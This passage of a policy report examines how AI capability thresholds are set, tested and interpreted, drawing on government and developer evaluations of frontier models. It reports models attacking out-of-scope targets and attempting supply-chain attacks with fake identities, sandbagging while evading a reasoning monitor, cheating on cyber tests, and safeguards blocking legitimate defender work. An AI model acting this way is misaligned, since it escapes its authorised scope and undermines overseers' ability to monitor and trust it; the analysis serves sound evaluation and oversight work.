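| Lets the public use it online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Lets the public use it with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
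| Admits only vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Keeps it inside the company | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

This gives some support to the executive order's policy of releasing a model to trusted partners first. But the low figures for vetted users depend on how well the vetting works, which Anterola and colleagues had to guess. A developer would have to cut criminals' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the central estimate below $1 billion. An auditor would need data on how often false identities, stolen accounts and cleverly worded requests get through to check this.

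Under the cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, a model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. No model had completed the attack before 2026. To avoid reacting to a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they specify, any success puts the lower end above zero (for 1 run in 10, it is about 0.25%), so one success is enough to meet the threshold.

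Such a rule would have treated two models from April 2026 the same way. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview had done better on the test, but Anthropic's policy required nothing for it. Anthropic still chose to limit the model to selected partners.

### Why biology has no comparable figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same calculation for biological weapons and concluded that they could not defend any number. Breach reports and crime surveys will eventually correct wrong estimates of cybercrime. For sophisticated biological attacks, however, there are effectively no modern attempts to count, nobody has observed a complete success, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. If each of these three inputs could be off by a factor of ten, the result could be off by a factor of a thousand.

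Experts can estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, but no one has published estimates that cover every stage, start from a clear baseline and have support across companies. The available tests mostly measure the early stages, where information is the main obstacle. Models score close to the maximum on written questions about planning. The hardest stages are obtaining, preparing and delivering the material, and no accepted test of AI assistance covers the last two.

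It is also unclear how to combine the stages. Multiplying their probabilities assumes a single route through each one. If an attacker could obtain the material in either of two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing that stage would be $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. Counting only one route would understate the danger by almost half.

Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would set if they had the missing estimates, rather than giving a number. A model would cross it by raising the chance of a successful attack by more than a chosen multiple, with its help concentrated at the hard stages. They use two as an example multiple, taken from Anthropic's own trials. Their scenarios involve mass casualties, so the threshold would not cover a smaller attack that killed 60 people, which California's law already counts as a catastrophe.

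For AI that speeds up AI research, they compared the companies' thresholds rather than trying to estimate harm. They took the one that would be triggered last, which is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. By their measure, Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's earlier models at about 2.7 times the normal rate. Outsiders can calculate this rate from benchmark scores, which is an advantage over the companies' wording. But a government that adopted the threshold would be taking it from the companies, and by design it would never be stricter than the most permissive company's.

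### Who should choose the level of risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first define how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help choose capability thresholds. They would have the company base most of its decisions on the capability thresholds because estimates of risk are still unreliable, as the ransomware example shows. Fixing a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it faces is acceptable, but a strict limit also gives it an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting a limit also requires weighing harm against benefit and deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk, so they consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds.

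A government that took this advice and set a limit in deaths or dollars would still need values for $N$, $P$ and $h$ to turn the limit into a capability threshold. Developers run many of the tests that indicate $P$, and they know how often criminals try to misuse their models. A government could therefore choose the acceptable level of harm independently but still depend on developers to work out which models exceed it.

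Some experts support taking the choice of thresholds away from developers. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk. One measure was for a third party to set "clear red lines" on risk or capability that, if crossed, would immediately halt development or deployment. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk, and 97% thought it technically feasible.

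That result doesn't necessarily show support for government thresholds, because a third party need not be a government. The question also combined a clear threshold, an outsider to set it and an automatic halt, so an expert might have agreed because of the halt without caring who set the threshold. Independent audits before release got more support, with 62% to 87% agreement. Only 7.9% of the respondents, about six people, came from industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what developers think.

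The experts also assumed, when rating each measure, that the law required it and that competent regulators oversaw it. Raman and colleagues are less demanding, advising governments to consult widely, leave a margin of safety and settle for "good, not perfect" thresholds while the data are poor. In the ransomware example, a government unsure of its inputs could lower the threshold from 5% to 2% and publish the reason, then raise it if evidence from real attacks showed that 2% was too cautious.

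## Choosing the test methods

The ransomware calculation converted a limit on harm into a success rate of 5%, but a model's success rate depends on how hard the test is. The same model would succeed more often on an easier network. A government that uses a developer's practice network therefore adopts its level of difficulty, whatever pass mark it sets.

The best public evidence on where government testers got their methods dates from late 2024, when the American centre was still the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they described a similar test of OpenAI's o1. Newer models have long overtaken both, but the two accounts give the origin of nearly every task in the tests.

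### What each method can show

Question sets are the cheapest method. In the sets that UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes, a language model marks the answers using a scoring guide from experts, and testers compare its marks with those of human experts. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but a model can pick up points by guessing. If it knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its score is

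$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 60% then means the model knows about 47% of the answers. If it can also rule out two wrong options whenever it doesn't know, the same score means it knows only 20%.

US AISI looked for this effect by rewriting five groups of 40 biology questions so that models had to supply the answer themselves. Scores generally fell, except in one group. Some of the lost marks had little to do with understanding. For example, o1 answered 380 for the length of a DNA fragment when the answer key had 379.

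The number of attempts also affects the score. On 33 questions about planning DNA cloning, o1 did worse than human experts when it answered each question once, but matched them when the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can give good written advice, so US AISI and UK AISI recommended laboratory studies with people once models reach expert level on such questions.

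Agent tasks test whether a model can do the work itself. The tester's software sends the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command, which the software runs on an isolated virtual computer. The software then adds the output to the record and sends the updated record to the model. This repeats until the model succeeds or its budget runs out. In a hacking task, the goal is usually to find a "flag", a random string hidden in the target system, so that a program can mark the result.

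Testers can't tell how close a model came to solving a task just from its failure to find the flag, so British testers went back to some of the tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed and gave it hints. On one task, it found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with help. On another, it failed even though a tester had given it the correct strategy and part of the code. A criminal with modest skills would probably have got stuck at the same points.

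A simulated network joins many such tasks into one attack. The agent has to find its way around, keep track of the passwords it has stolen and use them on the next machine. This is closer to the hospital example than separate puzzles are, but it costs more to build, and the result depends on what the builders left out. For example, if nobody watches the network for intruders, a clumsy attacker does as well as a careful one.

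In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model directly. At UK AISI, testers either take the model through the steps of a particular crime or start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far it gets. Experts can notice dangers that nobody wrote a question about. However, they usually try each scenario only once, so red-teaming can show that a model is able to do something but gives a poor estimate of how often it succeeds.

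Controlled trials measure uplift directly, but they need many participants. If 30% of novices complete a laboratory task without AI and 50% complete it with AI, a trial needs about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If AI instead raises success from 1% to 3%, the trial needs about 770 in each group, even though tripling the number of successful attackers could matter a great deal. The task must also be harmless, so the testers have to argue that skill at the harmless task carries over to the dangerous one.

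UK AISI uses these trials to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and then tracks models against that level with cheaper automated tests. A question set can therefore be useful if its designers have checked it against a trial. A government that borrowed the questions without the trial results would not know how to interpret the scores.

### Who made the tasks in 2024

Each institute ran its own tests, though they worked together on methods. Each hacking percentage in the table is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI rated its tasks by the skill a person would need to solve them. A "non-expert" has some technical background, such as a software engineer's, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

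| Part of the test | Tasks | Who made them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, US | LAB-Bench, five sets of questions | FutureHouse, a non-profit | Below human experts on three sets, level on one, slightly above on one | Below on four sets, level on one |
| Hacking, US | Cybench, 40 tasks | Stanford University researchers, from four hacking competitions | 32.5% | 45% |
| Hacking, UK | 32 private and 15 public tasks | UK AISI staff and outside experts; a New York University competition | 90% at non-expert level, 36% at apprentice level | 79% and 36% |
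| AI development, US | MLAgentBench | Stanford University researchers | 57% | 48% |
| Software and general reasoning, UK | Groups of related tasks | METR for more than half; also Meta, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Sad Servers | 66% on software, 47% on reasoning | 50% and 57% |
| Safeguards, US and UK | HarmBench, AgentHarm and Criminal Activity | Non-profit and university researchers; UK AISI with Gray Swan AI, a company; UK AISI | One attack got compliant answers to 78% of HarmBench requests | Not tested |

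(The summary of the o1 test gives 46% for apprentice-level tasks, while the detailed results give 36%.)

No AI developer is listed among the makers of the 87 hacking tasks, although UK AISI did not name its outside experts. Developers contributed more to the British tests of software and reasoning. In the Claude test, eight of the 14 groups of tasks came from METR. Three came from GAIA, a set of web research questions written by researchers including staff of Meta and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Two came from Sad Servers, a website where engineers practise repairing broken computers, and one came from OpenAI. By December the results covered 17 groups, 11 of them from METR.

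METR also supplied most of the estimates of how long the tasks take a human expert, so UK AISI took part of its measuring scale from METR along with the tasks. Capability thresholds had also reached the British government indirectly, through METR.

OpenAI contributed "Bugged Tools", a task in which a model has to notice when a tool it is using gives a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 72% of attempts and OpenAI's o1 in 24%, so OpenAI evidently gained no advantage from having written the task. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, which may explain much of the gap.

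The clearest case of a borrowed method is a way of adding up scores. MLAgentBench tasks measure different things, such as accuracy and speed, so US AISI put them on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best human score} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is usually the performance of the code the model starts with. US AISI credited OpenAI with inspiring this procedure but wrote its own implementation. Comparing the model with a typical engineer instead of the best human would raise every score, but the formula does not determine how much ability is dangerous.

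US AISI depended on Anthropic more directly when it tested Claude's safeguards. It needed a program to judge how helpful each answer to a harmful request was, but an ordinary model might refuse to read such material. The institute therefore graded Claude's answers with a non-public version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had not been trained to refuse.

US AISI compared the grader's scores with those of its own staff on 50 answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, the scores matched on 32 answers and were within one point of each other on 47. Where they disagreed, the grader usually rated the answer as more helpful to the attacker, which made the safeguards look worse. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the grader favoured Anthropic. But staff had adjusted the grader on these same 50 answers, so it may agree with them less closely on new ones.

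The testing methods also drew on government knowledge, little of which could have come from a developer's test. The Home Office suggested questions for Criminal Activity, and experts from the NSA and CISA reviewed records of o1's hacking attempts to judge how realistic the tasks were.

The published evidence indicates that the institutes took most of their tasks from universities, non-profits and their own staff. Biology could change this picture, because the companies had developed their threat models furthest there, and UK AISI tested both models' biological abilities but published none of the findings. LAB-Bench, which US AISI used, covers ordinary laboratory research and contains no questions about weapons.

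Borrowing a task also doesn't guarantee comparable results. In the second of its two tests, US AISI allowed more messages per attempt on MLAgentBench and more attempts per task, and Claude's average fell from 57% to 49%. The drop could be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of six or seven points. On the British apprentice-level tasks, the same model's score rose from 36% on 14 tasks to 46% on 13. A government that runs a developer's tasks with its own settings should be careful about comparing its score with the developer's.

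### Tools that governments built

UK AISI's free Inspect software, which some developers have adopted, handles the practical parts of an evaluation, including prompts, multi-turn conversations, tools for agents and automatic scoring. US AISI adapted two sets of university-developed tasks, Cybench and MLAgentBench, to run on Inspect for its test of an American company's model.

Sharing software makes it easier to repeat someone else's test. It may also spread mistakes, because a flaw in a standard agent could make every tester who uses it underestimate the same models. Developers who adopt Inspect still decide what to test with it, so they rely on the government less than a government relies on a developer when it copies that developer's threshold.

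The British hacking tests also used an original difficulty scale, with seven levels from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. Most of the 47 tasks were at the non-expert and apprentice levels, and none was above the level of a veteran expert, so the tests could not measure state-level skill. UK AISI explained that automated tests at that level are inherently difficult to prepare.

UK AISI's private tasks also helped check for memorisation. A model may have seen a public competition's solutions during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks, which is consistent with some memorisation, but the public and private tasks also differed in difficulty.

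By 2026 the institute had a much harder test, "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent explores the network, then must exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and analyse software to reach a protected internal database and copy its contents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the record of a run grows too long for the model to handle, the software condenses it.

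Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, though Anterola and colleagues used a count of 2. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

The jump from 3 to 6 need not reflect a large change in ability. If a model completes each step with probability $q$, independently of the others, it finishes all 32 with probability $q^{32}$:

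$$q^{32} = 0.3 \;\Rightarrow\; q \approx 96.3\% \qquad\qquad q^{32} = 0.6 \;\Rightarrow\; q \approx 98.4\%$$

A gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the completion rate. This is only approximate, because steps vary in difficulty and an agent can retry some of them, but it shows why testers record milestones as well as completions. A model that always failed on the last step would complete no more tasks than one that always failed on the first, despite being far more capable.

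Testers also have to choose a budget for each attempt and for the test as a whole. In the 2024 Cybench test, each attempt ended after 100 messages from the model. Cutting this to 50 would have lowered Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point, whereas o1 kept solving tasks late in its attempts. Both institutes also spent far less on each model than a human expert would have cost. A budget that was ample for one model can be too small to show what its successor can do, so a government that copied a developer's old budget might get a falsely reassuring result.

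Other researchers now build on The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses data from its runs to study how scores rise with the amount of computing, and Anterola and colleagues based their proposed cyber threshold on completing The Last Ones. A developer that adopted that threshold would use a government-designed test to measure its own compliance.

### American test platforms

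The American centre has relied more on existing benchmarks. According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B together in October and November 2024, using three public benchmarks. OpenAI had published two of them: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in fourteen languages. The third, Stanford's SQuAD2.0, tests whether a model can answer questions from a passage of text.

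This exercise borrowed more from a developer than either of the joint tests did, but it had less bearing on safety because none of its three benchmarks measures a dangerous ability. The institutes acknowledged that models had probably come close to the maximum score on at least two of them. They wrote that they wanted to learn how to run a test jointly, not to find out anything new about the model, so a familiar benchmark was a sensible choice.

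In July 2026 NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Data that developers have not seen would avoid the problem of memorised answers. But exclusive data can still come from industry, as Scale AI's work with the American centre on DualChem illustrates, so a government platform may still use questions that industry wrote. To judge the platform's independence, an outsider would need to know who wrote each data set and whether that supplier also worked for the developers under test.

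### How developers shape a test they did not write

Even when a government writes every task itself, the developer can limit what the test shows, because it decides which version of the model the testers receive, how long they have it and what information they get about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these conditions into three access levels.

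| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers and reasoning; use versions without refusals; switch safety filters off | The main safeguards, the system prompt and brief assurances about internal tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also train the model further, see the probabilities behind its answers and see how filters respond | Also a detailed description of internal test methods | A significant jump in capability |
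| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | A release decision that depends on the result |

All three levels include at least the 20 business days of testing that the EU Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those tests were too short to meet even the lowest level, regardless of how good the evaluators' access was in other respects.

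When testers have little time, the deadline largely determines which methods they can use. UK AISI divides its testing into three tiers. The first is a light round of automated tests, which takes one to two weeks including checks and reporting. The second uses attacks and prompts tailored to the model, with some expert red-teaming, and takes one to two weeks to run. The third is full red-teaming, possibly with a trial on human participants, and takes several weeks. The institute moves up a tier when the previous one produces worrying results. A developer that allows one week has in effect chosen automated tests, even if it never mentions methods, and testers who find a worrying result on the fifth day have no time to follow it up before release.

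The version of the model tested matters just as much. OpenAI gave the institutes an early o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, which helped them measure its underlying ability. But this version had faults in using tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added ways to recover from errors. They still warned that a better-adjusted version might do better. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

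Access to a model's reasoning and to a version without safeguards helps testers interpret a failure. If a model fails to attack a practice network, testers may be able to tell from its written reasoning whether it refused or lacked the ability. Testers who have only the commercial product may have to break its safeguards before they can measure a dangerous ability, which leaves less time for the measurement itself.

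Deeper levels of access make additional test methods possible. Testers who can see the probabilities behind a short answer can read how likely the model is to give it, instead of asking repeatedly. This helps much less with a 32-step attack, where the model makes thousands of choices. Testers who can train the model further can check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that prompting misses. At AL3, they might find signs that a model is deliberately performing badly. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had AL3 access to a closed commercial model.

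Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its design, and notes on how to defeat a filter would help criminals. A longer test takes up staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change so much during 20 business days that the results no longer describe the product. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for example by letting testers work through a controlled interface that never exposes the model itself, and they consider AL2 feasible now. They based the levels on published information and their reading of the EU Code, so they may have missed private arrangements. Government testers sometimes get more access than other outsiders. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the American and British institutes several versions of their safety filters.

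Information from the developer can improve a test while making it less independent. If a company's engineers have found an agent program that doubles the model's success rate, testers without that program will underestimate the danger. Testers who use it, though, adopt part of the company's evaluation method. Refusing the help would be a mistake when the aim is to find the most a model can do, but testers can also run their own agent and report both scores.

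The same applies to a company's internal results. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested to METR that the evaluators' findings did not contradict its own. Such an assurance alone can't show whether both sides missed the same thing. Full reports would let testers look for gaps and badly chosen thresholds, but testers who read them first may adopt the company's view of where the danger lies. They could reduce that risk by writing and running their own test plan before opening the company's reports, provided the company has given them enough time for both the testing and the reading.

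## Deciding what a test result means

After a test, someone has to compare the score with a threshold and decide whether the model has reached it. The NSA does this in secret for models covered by the executive order. The developer makes the public decision, usually in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model. Many of these cards include government findings, but the developer decides how much weight to give them.

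### OpenAI's decision that Astra was Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model the company rated Critical, the higher of its two cyber levels. That level covers models that can attack well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI reached this decision over about a month. In August, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level because preliminary results were so strong. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), no model had posed a risk at this level before.

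OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a version of the browser without some of the official release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

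The security company Irregular also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI therefore had some room for interpretation. Its threshold refers to "many hardened" systems, while its experts described success against two, and Irregular's results could have supported an argument that Astra fell short. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which required stronger safeguards. This is some evidence against the suspicion that developers always read their own results leniently. (A cynic might add that a Critical rating also advertises how capable the model is.)

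OpenAI cites no government test in the card as evidence for this decision. In April, by contrast, it included tests by CAISI and UK AISI in its assessment of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities. The NSA may have reached its own conclusion when the American government reviewed Astra, but OpenAI doesn't cite one in explaining the Critical rating.

Even when OpenAI included government tests, it had to decide what the results meant. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts and passed an average of 71.4% of its expert-level hacking tasks. OpenAI classed the model as High, but its definition of that level contains no number, so another company could have accepted the same figures and reached a different conclusion.

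### What became of the British findings on Astra

UK AISI's findings appear elsewhere in the Astra card, in the parts on whether the model stays within its instructions and whether people can monitor it.

For the first question, UK AISI built a new test. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which previous attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. In some runs it attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. It used fake identities and made legitimate contributions to open-source software to win the developers' trust, then tried to slip in malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside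 targets in 2 of 500 runs.

UK AISI was cautious about what this meant. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But UK AISI also noted that other companies' models had acted outside their instructions after wrongly believing that parts of their environment were simulated. UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests, and in October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

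OpenAI's own similar test had a more reassuring result. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, which the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In the card's opening overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, and does not mention the British result. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

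Both findings could be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. A model could learn to leave planted targets alone and still misuse an open internet connection. However, a reader who saw only OpenAI's comparison would conclude that the new model was better behaved in this respect, while one who saw only UK AISI's would conclude the opposite.

The second set of British findings concerned monitoring. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write this reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. UK AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had not tested whether Astra does so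 and made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in its ability to monitor Astra's reasoning. It released the model anyway, explaining that its own alignment evaluations made it confident that Astra respects restrictions. UK AISI's test of whether Astra respects restrictions was less encouraging. OpenAI had reasons to discount that result, including some from UK AISI itself, but OpenAI decided which evidence should prevail.

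OpenAI also made the final decision internally. Its staff wrote a confidential report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card only summarizes the report, because the full version includes details that might help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the British findings affected the decision, or whether they led OpenAI to change anything.

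### Anthropic's judgement on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The judgement about CB-2 relied partly on a comparison with Mythos 5, a model from June. Anthropic assessed that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had been unsure when it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

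Uncertainty about the first model therefore carries over to the second. Suppose Anthropic were 80% sure that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 and 90% sure that Opus 5 was no more dangerous. These two judgements would guarantee only 70% confidence that Opus 5 was below CB-2, because there could be up to a 30% chance that at least one was wrong. Anthropic didn't publish figures like these, and it may have had other evidence that made it more confident. But a reader who sees "not CB-2" in two successive cards could easily mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first.

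It is also hard to tell exactly where Anthropic set the boundary. Significant help for well-resourced attackers comes close to its threat model for novel weapons, in which AI replaces a world-leading specialist. Anthropic had to judge that the help was significant but still less than such a specialist would contribute, and test scores don't settle that question.

UK AISI also contributed to the Opus 5 card by testing the model on simulated networks. Anthropic reported these tests alongside five evaluations of cyber capability. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so UK AISI's results could not trigger stronger safeguards under it.

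*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This matters partly because Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score on many tests, so Anthropic also relied on judgement to conclude that catastrophic risks remained low. An overall assessment can take account of evidence that no single test captures, but it also means that a government tester cannot point to a particular result that would have required a different conclusion.

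### Three successes in ten attempts

Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of its first 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (an exact 95% binomial interval). Whether the model has reached a threshold depends on the pass mark.

If the threshold is that the model can complete the attack at least once, Mythos Preview has reached it. If the model must succeed at least half the time, its 3 successes in 10 attempts fall short, but the test does not rule out a true rate of 50%, because a model with that rate would still get three or fewer successes about 17% of the time. If the model must succeed 80% of the time, the test is clear evidence that it falls short, because a model that reliable would do this badly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tests.

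A tester also has to choose what to do when the interval includes the pass mark. It can treat the threshold as met unless the test rules that out, or only once the test shows that the model has met it. The table applies both rules to Mythos Preview's result, to the 2 of 10 reported for GPT-5.5, and to the 6 of 10 that a newer version of Mythos Preview achieved.

| Rule | 2 of 10 (3% to 56%) | 3 of 10 (7% to 65%) | 6 of 10 (26% to 88%) |
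|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | Met | Met | Met |
| At least 50%, going by the score alone | Not met | Not met | Met |
| At least 50%, unless the test rules it out | Met | Met | Met |
| At least 50%, only if the test proves it | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| At least 80%, unless the test rules it out | Not met | Not met | Met |

With a pass mark of 50%, the cautious tester acts after two successes in ten attempts, while the tester who wants proof waits for nine. They disagree about any result from two to eight. With 100 attempts, they disagree only between 40 and 60 successes, so some of these disputes would disappear if developers gave testers more time and computing power.

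More attempts do not help if testers disagree about what counts as a success. OpenAI's biology tests include 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge. The pass mark is 80%, which is what experts score as a group when their most common answer to each question is used. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refusals in its own tests, which would make the score about 86%.

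Successes can also be misleading. In one OpenAI test, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but broke in using a different one it had learned about in training. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A pass mark therefore needs a rule for which successes count. A government that adopts a company's pass mark without that rule may reach a different result than the company would from the same answers.

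### Acting on doubt or waiting for proof

Companies have sometimes strengthened their protections without proof that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies took similar steps in 2025, when tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

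A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $H$ the harm if a dangerous model goes out without protection, and $C$ the cost of the protection. If the protection works, it is worth having when

$$pH > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the protection costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, it is worth having once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Waiting until the probability reaches 95% would make sense only if the protection cost almost as much as the harm.

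The calculation also shows why it matters who applies the rule. Most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on people other than the developer. A developer that expected to bear only $500 million of the $10 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, would find the protection worthwhile only if the probability were above 20%. It could report its test results honestly and still set a threshold twenty times as high as the public would want.

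Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Defenders need to show that a software flaw is exploitable when deciding what to repair first, but Astra completed only 2.4% of a set of requests to do this under the standard safeguards. It completed 92% for vetted defenders with special access. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

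A rule of acting on doubt also becomes harder to satisfy as models improve, because a low score is less reassuring if the model could be underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. It has not shown that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to, but a tester who wants to rule out a danger now has to consider that it might.

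Companies apply the cautious rule unevenly. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, after the model passed three of four tests. At the Critical level, Astra failed all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need Critical safeguards. Yet OpenAI writes that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a lower bound cannot rule out greater capability. The company used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the pass marks for three of these tests, and said that setting them was difficult. Anthropic had doubts about Mythos 5 but likewise did not treat it as having reached CB-2.

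Higher thresholds tend to require more expensive safeguards, so some reluctance to act on weak evidence is understandable. But the possible harm is also greater at those levels, and if it grows faster than the cost of the safeguards, developers should act on less evidence. OpenAI did follow the cautious rule for Astra's cyber abilities in August, when it tightened internal controls before deciding whether the model was Critical.

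### Who should give the verdict

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that it did not certify models as safe because safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice" and its own evaluations were not comprehensive. It described itself as a "secondary check" and did not guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate. Its work on Astra was similarly limited. It examined only a narrow range of misbehaviour, had little time, and could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor the model during long tasks.

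These limits are a reason to let the developer decide whether to release a model. If officials certified a model based on such tests, they would be claiming far more than the testers knew. If the model then caused harm, the company could point to the certificate, and officials might be slow to admit that they had been wrong. The developer also has more information and can act sooner. OpenAI could restrict work on Astra in August because it saw the early results and controlled the computers. Under the current arrangement, OpenAI is clearly responsible for having released Astra.

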